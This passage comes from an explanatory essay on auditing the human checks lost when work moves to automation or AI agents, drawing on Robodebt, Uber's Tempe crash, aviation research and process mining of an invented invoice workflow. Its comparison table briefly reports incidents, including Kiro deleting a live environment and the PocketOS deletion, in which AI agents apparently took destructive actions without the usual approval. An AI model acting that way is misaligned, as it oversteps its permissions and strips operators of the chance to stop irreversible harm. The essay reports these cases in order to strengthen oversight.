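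According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank had claimed the bot was reducing the number of calls. Union members reported that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 people and let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

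The bank didn't specify in its statement what it had failed to consider. The union says management admitted overlooking the likelihood that a rise in calls would continue for several months. This is one side's account of a dispute, and the bank has not published call figures that would settle it.

Either way, the bank admitted misjudging how much work remained. Nobody has published a list of what staff noticed during calls that the bot did not, so the case is poor evidence about lost judgements. It is more useful as a warning about how organisations decide that a role is redundant. If the union is right, the people answering the phones could have told the bank that its count was wrong, just as Robodebt's compliance officers could have explained why averaging failed. The bank was also fortunate to change its mind within weeks, while it could still offer people their old jobs. After a year,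 it would probably have had to train new staff who had never done the work without the bot.

### The second operator in Uber's test cars

A fatal crash provides much better evidence of what a removed role had contributed. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

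The operator's phone had streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. The automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one. When it determined that a collision was imminent, its design left the emergency response to the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

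Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's path and tagged anything unusual for the engineers. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* gives a fuller list of duties: identifying abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and communicating with the base. Uber then fitted a tablet that made tagging simpler, gave the task to the person in the driver's seat and removed the second operator. It told investigators that one person could now do both jobs and that the change let it run more test cars.

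Judged by the written duties, the decision wasn't careless, because Uber had found the task that took up most of the second operator's attention, made it easier and reassigned it. But neither description of the role mentions monitoring the driver. The NTSB thought the second operator had done this anyway, simply by being there. A driver would find it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB described the role as a way to detect and act on hazards, and also as "a reminder of the vehicle operator's responsibilities".

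Cutting the role may also have weakened an even less visible check, operators reporting each other. Uber encouraged these reports, but once each car had only one person in it, hardly anyone could see a violation and report it. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB did not describe this mechanism, but it concluded that removing the second operator made the effects of Uber's poor oversight worse. No colleague had ever reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

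The evidence doesn't prove that a second person would have saved the pedestrian. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the operator's failure to watch the road and cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency, but didn't separately list the removal of the second operator. Elsewhere the board concluded that the removal had reduced "safety redundancies", which is a weaker claim. Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but that total combines months with two people in the car and months with one, so it doesn't show how much the second person helped.

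Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere. The NTSB considered the loss of the second operator more significant because Uber had already removed or weakened other protections. Each decision had a sensible reason, and someone assessing either one alone could have assumed that the other protection was still there. An inventory should therefore record what else would catch a mistake if a particular check failed, and somebody has to update that entry whenever one of those protections changes.

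When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in the car again. It also installed a camera system that sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that these two changes began to address the poor oversight that had contributed to the crash.

### Seven questions to ask at a decision point

The failures described so far suggest seven questions that an organisation can ask at each decision point in its workflow. The first two are easy to confuse, but two Robodebt cases illustrate the difference. Ms H's employment dates were wrong. Mr S's annual income was right, but averaging didn't suit his irregular pay, so someone could have carefully verified the figure and still sent him a false debt.

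The last column records whether people used to make each check, because the automation can't have removed a check that nobody made. Such a check may still be worth adding.

| Question | Case | What nobody established in time | Did people make this check before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the facts true of this case? | Ms H's Robodebt notice | Whether she had worked for the business all year | Yes. Officers used to get payroll records from employers |
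| Does the rule apply? | Mr S's Robodebt notice | Whether averaging suited a casual worker's pay | Yes, under guidelines that made averaging a last resort |
| Was there intent? | Michigan's fraud findings | Whether claimants had meant to mislead the agency | Unknown. The agency did not compare its findings with earlier practice |
| Is the source current? | Amazon's retail outages | Whether the wiki was still accurate | Unknown. Amazon describes only the error |
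| Can the action be undone? | PocketOS | Whether the deletion would be immediate and permanent | In part. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not |
| Is the other person paying attention? | Uber's test car in Tempe | Whether the operator was watching the road | Probably. The NTSB inferred it from the second operator's presence |
| Should this be done at all? | Kiro and Cost Explorer | Whether deleting a live environment was a reasonable fix | Reportedly. Employees said that such changes normally needed a second approval |

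## Recording how the work was done before, or rebuilding it afterwards

An organisation needs a list of its decision points before it can ask those seven questions. If the people who did the work have left, it has to rebuild that list from access records, closed cases, complaints and whatever former staff remember.

### An invented payment workflow

An invented company receives 12,000 supplier invoices a quarter. Until the end of last year, clerks matched each invoice to the order and the delivery record, a supervisor approved any invoice above €5,000, and a treasury officer released the payments to the bank. An AI agent now does all three jobs, and the supervisor sees only invoices above €50,000. The clerks have left, the treasury officer has moved to another department, and the supervisor has kept her job.

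Suppose 9,600 of the invoices are for €5,000 or less, 2,280 are for between €5,000 and €50,000, and 120 are for more. The supervisor used to approve 2,400 invoices a quarter and now approves 120. An organisation chart would show no change in her position, although she now approves 95% fewer invoices.

### Where to draw the boundary

A record of only the three jobs that the agent took over would leave out other people who can stop a bad invoice. In the invented company, the purchasing team places the orders and the warehouse records deliveries. After payment, department heads read their monthly costs, and suppliers send statements of what they think the company owes. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, the query about "fandation" came from a bank that was only routing the payment.

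The inventory should include these neighbours because their checks may make up for a lost check. The neighbours may also have relied on the people who left. A warehouse worker who was unsure how to record half a delivery could phone a clerk. With nobody to phone, the worker may mark the delivery as complete, and the agent will match the invoice and pay it.

A sensible rule is to include the teams immediately before and after the agent's work, and to add others only when a case or a conversation points to them. The inventory needs only these teams' decisions about the same invoices. Without that limit, it could grow to cover the whole company.

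The record should also describe the work as it was before the first change made to prepare for the automation, because the day the agent went live may be too late. Robodebt's officers had stopped asking employers for pay records more than a year before the scheme went fully online, so a record made just before then would have left out that check.

### Who should do the work

A small group can do this if it includes someone who did the job, someone from a neighbouring team, and someone who knows exactly what the agent can read and do. The person who promised the savings should not lead it. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, published in 2003 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns that enthusiasm for a plan or pressure on a budget can make it hard for managers to be objective, so it recommends that independent experts review the plans.

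Staff have interests as well. A clerk whose job is at risk has a reason to overstate the importance of each look at an invoice. HSE acknowledges the "emotions and agendas involved" but still wants employers to involve staff in the decisions, because staff know how the work is really done. It also warns managers not to miss a serious issue among ordinary complaints. The group can write down what the clerk reports and separately note any evidence for it.

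### What each entry should contain

Each check gets its own entry, even if the same person made several checks at one decision point.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Decision point | The step and the choice it offered, such as "approve the invoice or refuse it" |
| Who held it | The role, and the names of the people who did it, so that someone can find them later |
| Information used | Everything the person looked at or already knew, including phone calls, and what they did when something was missing |
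| Power to stop | What the person could do without asking anyone else |
| Check | The condition that had to hold, such as "the company has not already paid for these goods" |
| Evidence | Where the entry came from, and whether anything shows that people made the check in practice |
| Current replacement | What tests the condition now, and what else would catch the mistake if that failed. "Nothing" is a valid answer |
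| Owner | A named person who updates the entry when the agent, its access or a neighbouring team changes |

The evidence field matters most in the early stages, when much of the list is guesswork. An entry is confirmed if a record shows that people made the check, or if someone who did the job says they did. Otherwise, the group should label it a candidate. Without that label, a reasonable guess from the first week can be mistaken for fact by the time somebody has to pay for a replacement check.

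### While the staff are still there

Industries where a mistake can kill people already have methods for recording duties before they change who does the work. HSE wrote its guidance for oil, gas and chemical installations and also applies it to railways and nuclear sites. The guidance's list of relevant changes begins with business process re-engineering, the kind of redesign that Hammer promoted. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) also covers organisational change that results from new technology, which would include giving a team's work to an agent.

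HSE asks employers to map tasks and people from the old organisation to the new one. The employer lists everyone the change affects and what each person does, including paperwork, communication and duties outside the daily routine, such as a role in an emergency. The employer also records the skill and time each task requires. Comparing the two organisations can reveal tasks that nobody has taken over, or several tasks that one person would have to do at the same time.

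HSE also recommends scenario assessments, in which the employer works through foreseeable upsets and emergencies with the proposed staffing. A map of routine tasks won't show how staff would handle these under the new arrangement. A payments office might work through a week when the ordering system is down, or one when a large supplier changes banks.

HSE warns that the danger of losing informal knowledge is "easy to overlook". It says most sites have important skills, relationships and activities that nobody has recorded, and employers have to talk to the people involved to record them. It advises employers not to cut staff until the necessary actions are complete, and to review the effects again six months to a year later, because the damage can be slow to appear.

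Employers should also start measuring before the change so that they have something to compare with later. This step is easy to skip, and the omission is hard to correct afterwards. In the last quarter before the change, the invented company could have had its clerks record how many invoices they held, why they held them and how often they phoned suppliers, but it can't collect those figures now.

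The guidance is based on HSE's experience of sites, and HSE doesn't compare employers that mapped duties with employers that didn't. Its main example is a 1992 fire that killed five employees at Hickson & Welch, a chemical works in Castleford, while workers were cleaning a vessel containing unstable sludge. A recent reorganisation had left inexperienced team leaders to organise the job under an overworked area manager. The case is good evidence that a reorganisation can weaken supervision, but it doesn't show that mapping duties would have prevented the deaths. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* nevertheless lists the 2003 sheet as core guidance for major-hazard sites.

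Britain's nuclear operators keep such a record permanently, called the nuclear baseline. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) sets out what it should cover, which is every post or role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, immediately or later, along with the number of people and the skills required. Operators assess any proposed staffing change against this baseline.

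ONR tells operators to include anyone whose work may affect safety, regardless of rank. This means continuing below supervisors to the level where the work has no effect on safety, and including roles at a distant headquarters. In the invented company, the same rule would include the warehouse worker who signs for deliveries.

ONR also expects operators to avoid having the same person carry out an activity and oversee it. An agent that matches an invoice and then approves it combines these two roles. Operators also need to show that the person covering each role has the time and skill to do it properly.

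The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, has operators define the capability they need before they record the organisation chart and its posts. An employer that starts from the chart can easily assume that its existing jobs match the work it needs done.

A baseline would still miss many implicit judgements. If Uber had kept one for its test cars, the baseline would have listed the second operator as someone who tagged events on a laptop, and probably not as the reason the driver kept watching the road. The baseline is more useful as a list of people to observe and talk to.

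### Listing what the second pilot does

Aviation researchers have recorded duties in much finer detail. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, managed a research project on whether airlines could fly with fewer pilots, and the researchers first had to establish what two pilots do.

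*Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (Roelen, 2023) sets out 26 scenarios for the cruise phase of a flight, such as a radio call, a storm ahead or an engine failure. For each step in a scenario, a table lists the tasks of the flying pilot, the monitoring pilot and the aircraft's systems. It shows these beside the tasks when one pilot is at the controls and the other is resting.

When two pilots steer around a storm, they divide six tasks between them. The flying pilot selects the new path and carries out the change of course. The monitoring pilot discusses the path with air traffic control, cross-checks the flying pilot's selection, monitors the change of course and informs the cabin crew. A pilot flying alone does four of these tasks, and the cross-check and the monitoring disappear. An analyst who asked only whether one pilot could complete the manoeuvre would miss their loss.

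Roelen drew on scientific literature, aircraft manuals and information from commercial pilots, so many of these duties were already in writing. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives the results of a survey for the same project, in which crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. Nobody reports such events systematically, so there are no reliable figures to check this against. The survey also didn't define "subtle incapacitation", and the researchers assume that the answers include severe tiredness. The rate is therefore rough, but it is good evidence that pilots were noticing incapacitation in each other, which an analyst could not have learned from incident reports.

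Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, then considered what could replace the second pilot. They cite a 1971 simulation in which crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. They made that average the standard for any automatic detector, and found no equipment that could match a human colleague.

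Cabin crew could look in on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, and an inventory should include neighbouring checks like this. They would probably notice a problem later than a pilot in the next seat, though, and might miss subtle signs. Some cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

The researchers found no adequate replacement for cross-checking. In one simulator session, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together.

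Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying this way is as safe as flying with two pilots, which is a weaker claim than that it is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, and the wrong-airport error was a single mistake by one pilot. In another simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of solo flying. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a pilot would manage alone.

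A payments office can borrow Roelen's layout by listing situations, such as an invoice with no order, a change of bank details or an urgent request from a director, and recording what each person did in them. It can then write what the agent does beside each task and look for tasks the agent doesn't do. Starting from situations works better than from job descriptions, because people often remember what they did about an invoice with no order more easily than they can list their duties.

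### When the staff have already gone

An organisation that has lost the staff who did the work can still partly reconstruct how they did it. It makes sense to start with records, then approach former staff once there are specific cases to show them.

The first step is to compare the old access rights and approval limits with the new ones. Records of the old ones may remain in system backups, in the requests IT staff processed when people left, and in the policy on who could approve how much. For each role, the group lists what the person could see, change, approve and release, then does the same for the agent.

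In the invented company, the clerks could change a supplier's bank details and the treasury officer could release payments, but neither could do both. The agent can do both, so a false change of bank details now has to get past only the agent before money moves, when it used to have to get past two people. The clerks could also read a shared mailbox where suppliers wrote to them, while the agent receives only the attached invoices.

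Access records show what people could do, which may be very different from what they did. The treasury officer may have released every batch without reading it. The records also leave out any check that needed no permission, such as remembering a supplier's last invoice or asking a colleague.

Next, the group draws a random sample of closed cases from when people made the decisions and from after the agent took over. The invoice sample should include cases that were paid, held and rejected, whereas Michigan's review covered only people the agency had penalised.

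A simple random sample of 300 from one quarter's 12,000 invoices would contain about 57 between €5,000 and €50,000, the band the supervisor no longer looks at, and about three above €50,000. The group should therefore sample each band separately, take more from the middle one, and weight the results by the number of invoices in each band if it wants an overall rate. It should also include extra cases that clerks held, because people intervened in those.

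Experienced people then decide the cases afresh. They might be the supervisor, clerks from another office or former staff who come back for a few days. The reviewers should see only what was available on the day of the original decision, so somebody first has to remove the outcome, the approver's notes and any later letters or credit notes. A reviewer who knows an invoice was a duplicate will find the signs obvious, and one who knows a colleague approved it may go along with the approval.

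Two reviewers should decide each case separately. If they disagree with each other on one case in ten, a similar rate of disagreement with the original decisions is no sign that anything has been lost.

The differences mean different things depending on who made the original decision.

| Original decision | Reviewer's decision | What may explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk held the invoice | Pay | The clerk knew something that isn't in the file, or had no good reason to hold it |
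| A clerk paid the invoice | Hold | The reviewer makes a check that the clerk did not make, at least in this case |
| The agent paid the invoice | Hold | The agent lacks a check. Evidence about the clerks has to show whether they used to make it |
| The agent held the invoice | Pay | The agent is too cautious, or has caught something the reviewer missed |

Reviewers should write down their reason for each decision before they learn the outcome. A second person then sorts the reasons for the differences into categories. The seven questions about facts, rules, intent and so on are good starting categories, with two more for reviewer mistakes and for cases that could reasonably go either way. Each reason outside those two extra categories becomes a condition. If a reviewer writes "this supplier bills by the hour and this is a round sum", the condition is that the invoice fits the way this supplier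 normally charges.

Re-deciding cases misses anything that isn't recorded in the file, such as the search in Suchman's accounting office. A sample also tends to miss rare problems. If a problem affects a fraction *p* of invoices, the chance that a random sample of *n* invoices contains at least one affected invoice is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A problem that affects one invoice in 1,000 would occur about 12 times a quarter in the invented company, but a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing one.

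Even when reviewers find no examples in a random sample of *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a sample of 300 invoices, that limit is 1%, or 120 invoices a quarter.

Appeals, complaints and corrections help find the rare cases, because they come from all 12,000 invoices. In a payments office, the group would look for supplier queries, returned payments, credit notes, recovered duplicates and accounting entries that reverse an earlier one. It should record who noticed each mistake, since this often reveals a check by a neighbouring team that nobody had listed. It should also compare the periods before and after the agent arrived. If recovered duplicates doubled, the clerks had probably been stopping some duplicates, unless the company has changed suppliers or started looking harder.

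These records contain only mistakes that somebody noticed and had a reason to report, so they probably undercount double payments. Some corrections also arrive months later, when a supplier reconciles its accounts, so a low count in the agent's first quarter is weak evidence that few double payments occurred.

The last step is to trace former staff through personnel records, old colleagues or a union, and to pay them for their time. The group should include people who left unhappily, because they may be the ones who objected to the change. Interviewers can show them invoices that clerks held and reviewers would have paid, and ask what was wrong. Interviewers need some technique to get useful answers, but a real invoice is a much better prompt than a general question about the job.

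Former staff forget the routine errors they caught and remember the dramatic ones, and they may hold a grievance or want to protect their reputation. As Polanyi's examples suggest, they can also be honestly mistaken about which clue they used. But their accounts are probably the only source for a check that depended on a phone call or on knowing a particular supplier. System logs can show some of the timing and order of events that people no longer remember.

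### The first entries

After a few weeks, the invented company might have these three entries. They use job titles in the "who held it" and "owner" fields, where a real record would use people's names.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Match the invoice or hold it | Approve an invoice between €5,000 and €50,000 | Release a batch of payments |
| Who held it | Clerk | Supervisor | Treasury officer |
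| Information used | Order, delivery record, earlier invoices, supplier emails. If a paper was missing, the clerk asked for it | Invoice, department's budget, knowledge of current projects | List of payments and bank accounts. Unknown whether the officer saw recent changes to bank details |
| Power to stop | Hold any invoice and contact the supplier | Refuse, or ask the department head | Remove a payment from the batch |
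| Check | The company has not already paid for these goods under another invoice number | The department needed what it is paying for, at roughly this price | The bank account belongs to the supplier |
| Evidence | Confirmed. Four held invoices in the sample carry a clerk's note about an earlier payment | Confirmed in part. The supervisor describes refusing invoices, but nobody has counted them | Candidate. The access comparison shows that the officer could have checked |
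| Current replacement | The agent rejects repeated invoice numbers. Nothing compares the goods | Nothing before payment. Department heads may notice in their monthly costs | Nothing. The agent can change bank details and release the payment |
| Owner | Accounts payable manager | Finance director | Head of treasury |

A written procedure would probably have provided the first half of each entry. It would have included the rule that clerks match invoices, and the agent would have passed a test against that procedure because it rejects repeated invoice numbers. The clerks' notes on held invoices include the harder case, in which a supplier bills twice for the same goods under two numbers.

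The third entry is the least certain and may be the most urgent. The treasury officer still works for the company, so somebody can ask whether the officer ever looked at the bank accounts. Even if the officer never did, the company no longer separates changing an account from paying into it, and it can restore that separation by taking one of the two permissions away from the agent.

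## Finding decision points in system records

The invented company can ask its former treasury officer about those bank accounts, but the payment software may also have a record of every payment the officer removed from a batch. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover all 12,000 invoices in a quarter instead of a sample of 300. Process mining uses them to reconstruct how people did the work and to find where they chose one path over another.

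### What an event log contains

An event log has one row for each thing that happened to a case. A row needs at least a case number and an activity. Most business systems also record the time, the person or program responsible, and some details of the case. These five invented rows show what happened to one invoice in November, before the agent was deployed.

| Invoice | Activity | Time | Who | Amount | Supplier's bank details |
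|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Receive | 3 Nov, 09:12 | Mailbox software | €7,400 | Unchanged |
| 4471 | Match to order | 3 Nov, 10:40 | Clerk B | €7,400 | Unchanged |
| 4471 | Hold | 3 Nov, 10:52 | Clerk B | €7,400 | Unchanged |
| 4471 | Remove hold | 5 Nov, 14:20 | Clerk B | €7,400 | Unchanged |
| 4471 | Approve | 5 Nov, 16:05 | Supervisor | €7,400 | Unchanged |

Clerk B held an invoice that matched its order, then released it two days later. The log doesn't include a reason for either decision, but it includes the invoice, the clerk and the date, which is enough to ask Clerk B about both decisions.

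Few companies have this table ready. The invoice system may hold the first five columns and the supplier file the last one, so an analyst has to join them. A supplier file often contains only the current bank account, so the analyst also needs the history of changes to work out what Clerk B could have seen on 3 November.

Activity names can mislead too. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, a study of a medium-sized company, warns that the data in such firms' systems can be ambiguous. A "blocked" status might include both holds placed by a clerk and holds placed automatically by the software. Someone who used the system should explain each code before the analyst counts anything. The company should also export the logs before it switches the old system off.

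### Drawing the map

The simplest way to build a process map is to sort each invoice's events by time and count how often one activity directly follows another. The software then draws an arrow for each pair, labelled with the count. In the invented company, 12,000 invoices go from "receive" to "match", and 360 of those then go from "match" to "hold".

A place where the arrows split is a candidate decision point, but a split can also appear when two steps always happen but in either order. For example, the warehouse may record a delivery before or after the invoice arrives. More advanced discovery methods can distinguish these cases from real choices.

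Analysts often simplify a map by hiding rare paths, but this can also hide human checks. Only 3% of the invented company's invoices were held, so a map of the most common 95% would probably include no holds. De Leoni and Mannhardt note in *Decision Discovery in Business Processes* that discovery methods often discard infrequent behaviour as noise, although rare paths can matter for risk and fraud.

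Researchers studied a Dutch hospital's billing process with a method that keeps a rare path if data about the case helps to predict it. The method added six such paths to the process map. An expert at the hospital could explain one of them as the result of two exceptional types of case, including intensive care, but couldn't explain another, which led from "code not OK" to "billed". That path might reflect a judgement, a quirk of the software or a mistake, and the map alone isn't enough to tell which.

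Several kinds of trace suggest that somebody exercised judgement. All of them can have duller explanations.

| Trace in the log | What it may mean | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Something about the invoice looked wrong | The software holds every invoice of this type |
| Return to an earlier team | The clerk doubted the delivery record | A required field was blank |
| Repeated step | The clerk learned something and matched the invoice again | The screen froze and the clerk saved twice |
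| Reassignment | A colleague knew this supplier better | The first clerk went on holiday |
| Override | The clerk decided that a warning did not apply | Staff dismissed every warning of that kind |
| Free-text note | The clerk wrote down a reason | The note is a stock phrase |
| Unusually long wait | The clerk was waiting for the supplier's answer | The invoice arrived on a Friday evening |

Free-text notes are worth reading first because they may contain the reason. Waiting times are the weakest of these traces and mean little until the analyst has allowed for weekends, month-end queues and the supplier's usual waiting time.

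### Comparing the log before and after

Dumas and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a log to look for differences. Conformance checking compares what happened with the designed process, while variant analysis compares how the work was done for different groups of cases, such as those from two regions. Variant analysis is more useful here, because the official procedure probably never mentioned the judgements the organisation is looking for, and smaller firms may have no written procedure. The organisation can compare invoices processed before and after the agent was deployed.

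The analyst first matches the names that people and the agent's software use for the same action, since a hold may appear in the software as "escalate" or "request information". The analyst then calculates the share of invoices that took each path in each period, leaving out the weeks of the changeover. Paths that people used regularly and the agent never uses go to the top of the list. If the mix of invoices has changed, the analyst should compare similar invoices, for example by looking at those between €5,000 and €50,000 separately.

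All this depends on telling the agent's events apart from people's. If the agent works under a clerk's login, much as Amazon's coding agent reportedly worked with its operators' permissions, the log will record the agent's decisions as the clerk's. The company should give the agent its own account before the agent starts work.

Comparing one quarter before the agent arrived with one quarter after gives weak evidence of its effect, because people's habits also change without automation. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) tracked how often health workers used ten workarounds. Some rates stayed stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. With monthly figures for a year or more beforehand, an analyst can see whether holds fell when the agent started or had been falling already.

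### Predicting which invoices people held

A map can show where a decision point is and how many cases went each way, but not what distinguished the cases that went one way from those that went another. Decision mining tries to find that out. The name comes from Rozinat and van der Aalst's *Decision Mining in ProM* (2006), which treats each decision point as a classification problem. The method has four steps.

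1. Find a decision point on the map, such as the split after "match".
2. Label each past case with the path it took, using the first activity on that path. An invoice with a "hold" event was held, and any other was not.
3. List what the system had recorded about each case before the decision.
4. Fit a model that predicts the label from those features.

For the last step, they used a decision tree, which splits the cases by one feature at a time until most cases in each group took the same path. People can read the result as a set of rules. In their example, an insurance company gave a liability claim a full check if it was for more than 500 and the customer had a normal policy. Smaller claims, and all claims from customers with premium policies, got only a policy check. The features can also include times calculated from the log, such as how long a case waited.

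Mistakes are easiest to make in the third step. De Leoni and Mannhardt give the example of a loan that someone assessed before anyone had verified the application. The verification result is in the log, but it arrived too late to influence the assessment, so the analyst has to treat it as missing. In a payments office, a supplier's credit note might predict very well which invoices clerks held, but the clerks couldn't have used it to decide, because suppliers sent credit notes after clerks held invoices and complained.

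In the invented company, the tree's first split is whether the supplier had recently changed its bank details.

| Bank details | Held | Not held | Total | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently changed | 248 | 152 | 400 | 62% |
| Not changed | 112 | 11,488 | 11,600 | 1% |
| All invoices | 360 | 11,640 | 12,000 | 3% |

Clerks were about 64 times as likely to hold an invoice if the bank details had changed. This is strong evidence of a check, whether or not the procedure mentions it. The rule "hold the invoice if the bank details have changed" matches the clerk's decision for 248 + 11,488 = 11,736 invoices, or 97.8% of them.

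That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because clerks held so few invoices that a rule that never held anything would be right 97% of the time. A better measure is the share of holds the rule accounts for, which is 248 out of 360, or 69%. The other 112 holds are worth investigating because they may reflect judgements that nobody recorded.

Before treating them that way, the analyst should try other features, such as the amount, type of goods, how long the company has used the supplier, and which clerk handled the invoice. If clerks held most first invoices from new suppliers, that is a second check, and fewer holds remain unexplained. If one clerk made most of the 112 holds, that clerk may have known something the others didn't, or just been more cautious.

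With enough features, though, a tree can fit every hold by memorising the cases. Analysts usually guard against this by fitting the tree on some of the invoices and testing it on the rest. If the analyst sets aside a third of the invoices, the test set will contain only about 37 of the 112 holds, so the test provides only weak evidence for a rule that covers two or three of them.

Some holds may still have no pattern. De Leoni and Mannhardt give several reasons why recorded features may fail to predict a choice: workers may rely on context that the system doesn't contain, rules may conflict, people may sometimes make the wrong choice, and logging may fail. Only the first is the kind of unwritten judgement the inventory needs, and the log alone can't separate it from the others. Finding the reasons for the 112 requires interviewing the clerks.

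The 152 invoices that clerks let through despite new bank details are also worth investigating. If clerks had been following a simple rule about changed details, they would have held all 400. They may have recognised a supplier that had announced a merger, phoned first and been satisfied, or missed the change.

The 248 holds don't prove that the clerks were reacting to the new bank details, either. They may have been reacting to accompanying emails that sounded urgent or came from an odd address. Rozinat and van der Aalst say decision mining has the potential to "make tacit knowledge explicit", but a tree can only find recorded features that tend to accompany whatever the person noticed. If the clerks were reacting to the emails, an agent that copies the tree's rule would miss a strange email about an account that hasn't changed.

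After deployment, the agent holds 210 invoices a quarter, nearly all with recently changed bank details. If about 400 invoices a quarter still have changed details, the agent holds at most 52% of them, whereas the clerks held 62%. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. The check on changed bank details has only partly survived, though the agent may hold fewer invoices because it is better at recognising harmless changes.

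The other 112 holds have almost all disappeared. If the agent were making whatever checks led to them, it would place the same number of holds, give or take about 20, so chance can't explain the drop. The company doesn't yet know whether those holds caught any real problems, and finding out will take a separate test. Someone who looked only at the total would see a fall from 360 to 210 and might mistake it for efficiency.

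### Workarounds and recordings of people's screens

Researchers have also looked for workarounds, which *Forging the LongSWORD* (Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) defines as goal-driven changes that employees make to a process to overcome constraints they perceive. Workarounds matter to an inventory because they can add or remove checks. For example, a clerk might make an extra check by holding an invoice in the wrong queue until a supplier calls back, or one person might enter both of the approvals that should have come from two people.

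Löhr and colleagues build on SWORD, a framework for finding patterns in a log that may indicate a workaround, such as a case that takes far longer than usual or involves an unusual number of people. The analyst ranks cases by how far they depart from the average and shows the most extreme ones to someone who knows the work. This expert is essential because software can easily detect a deviation but has trouble distinguishing a workaround from a mistake or fraud.

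Machine learning hasn't removed that difficulty. In *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes*, Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues (2022) trained a deep-learning model to find workarounds in four real event logs. It worked best on processes with little variation and many different activities, but payments work varies most in the unusual cases that matter here. The model also learned from artificial workarounds that the researchers had inserted, so the results don't show how well it would find the ones that employees invent.

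Van der Waal and colleagues found that workers seemed to adopt a workaround because they each needed it, rather than because it spread from a colleague. If clerks' checks arise the same way, each clerk may have had different ones, and an analyst who studies the team's average will miss some.

All these methods use logs from business systems, which leave out most of what a clerk does between one recorded step and the next. Task mining records some of that work by tracking what an employee does in web pages and desktop programs. Dirnberger and colleagues (2023) recommend it for deciding which work suits software bots, because data from business systems often lacks the necessary detail. In the invented company, a recording might have shown Clerk B opening three old invoices from the same supplier in the 12 minutes between matching invoice 4471 and holding it. That would suggest what information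 the check needed, but not what the clerk was looking for.

The recorder also collects a lot of other data. According to *Data collected by Task Mining*, ServiceNow's product records login names, computer addresses, timestamps and on-screen information, which may include contract numbers and clients' names. It leaves out password fields. UiPath's *Protection of personal data and privacy of the users* describes a recorder that takes screenshots and captures clicks and movements in applications an administrator has enabled.

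Employees may refuse to accept this, as Meta found in 2026. In April the company announced plans to train its AI models on employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, recorded by a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it, according to a BBC report cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June it paused the whole program because sensitive data had become visible across the company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). By mid-September Meta had suspended it, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

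Meta wanted examples of how people use computers, not a list of the checks they make. But a company that records clerks just before replacing them collects the same kind of data, and its staff have even more reason to object. Recording a few volunteers for a week, only in the payment software, and agreeing on a date to delete the files would avoid much of the harm. Sitting beside a clerk for a day may reveal as much, and it lets the observer ask questions.

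### Mining the agent's own records

The log kept after the change can be much more detailed than the earlier one, because software can record every document an agent opens and every tool it uses. Engineers already collect such records to find faults, but usually in formats that process-mining tools can't readily analyse. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) converts them into standard event logs. Each event is a step such as receiving a request, calling the language model, using a tool or passing the work to another agent. The log can also include the step's cost and any reasoning the model wrote.

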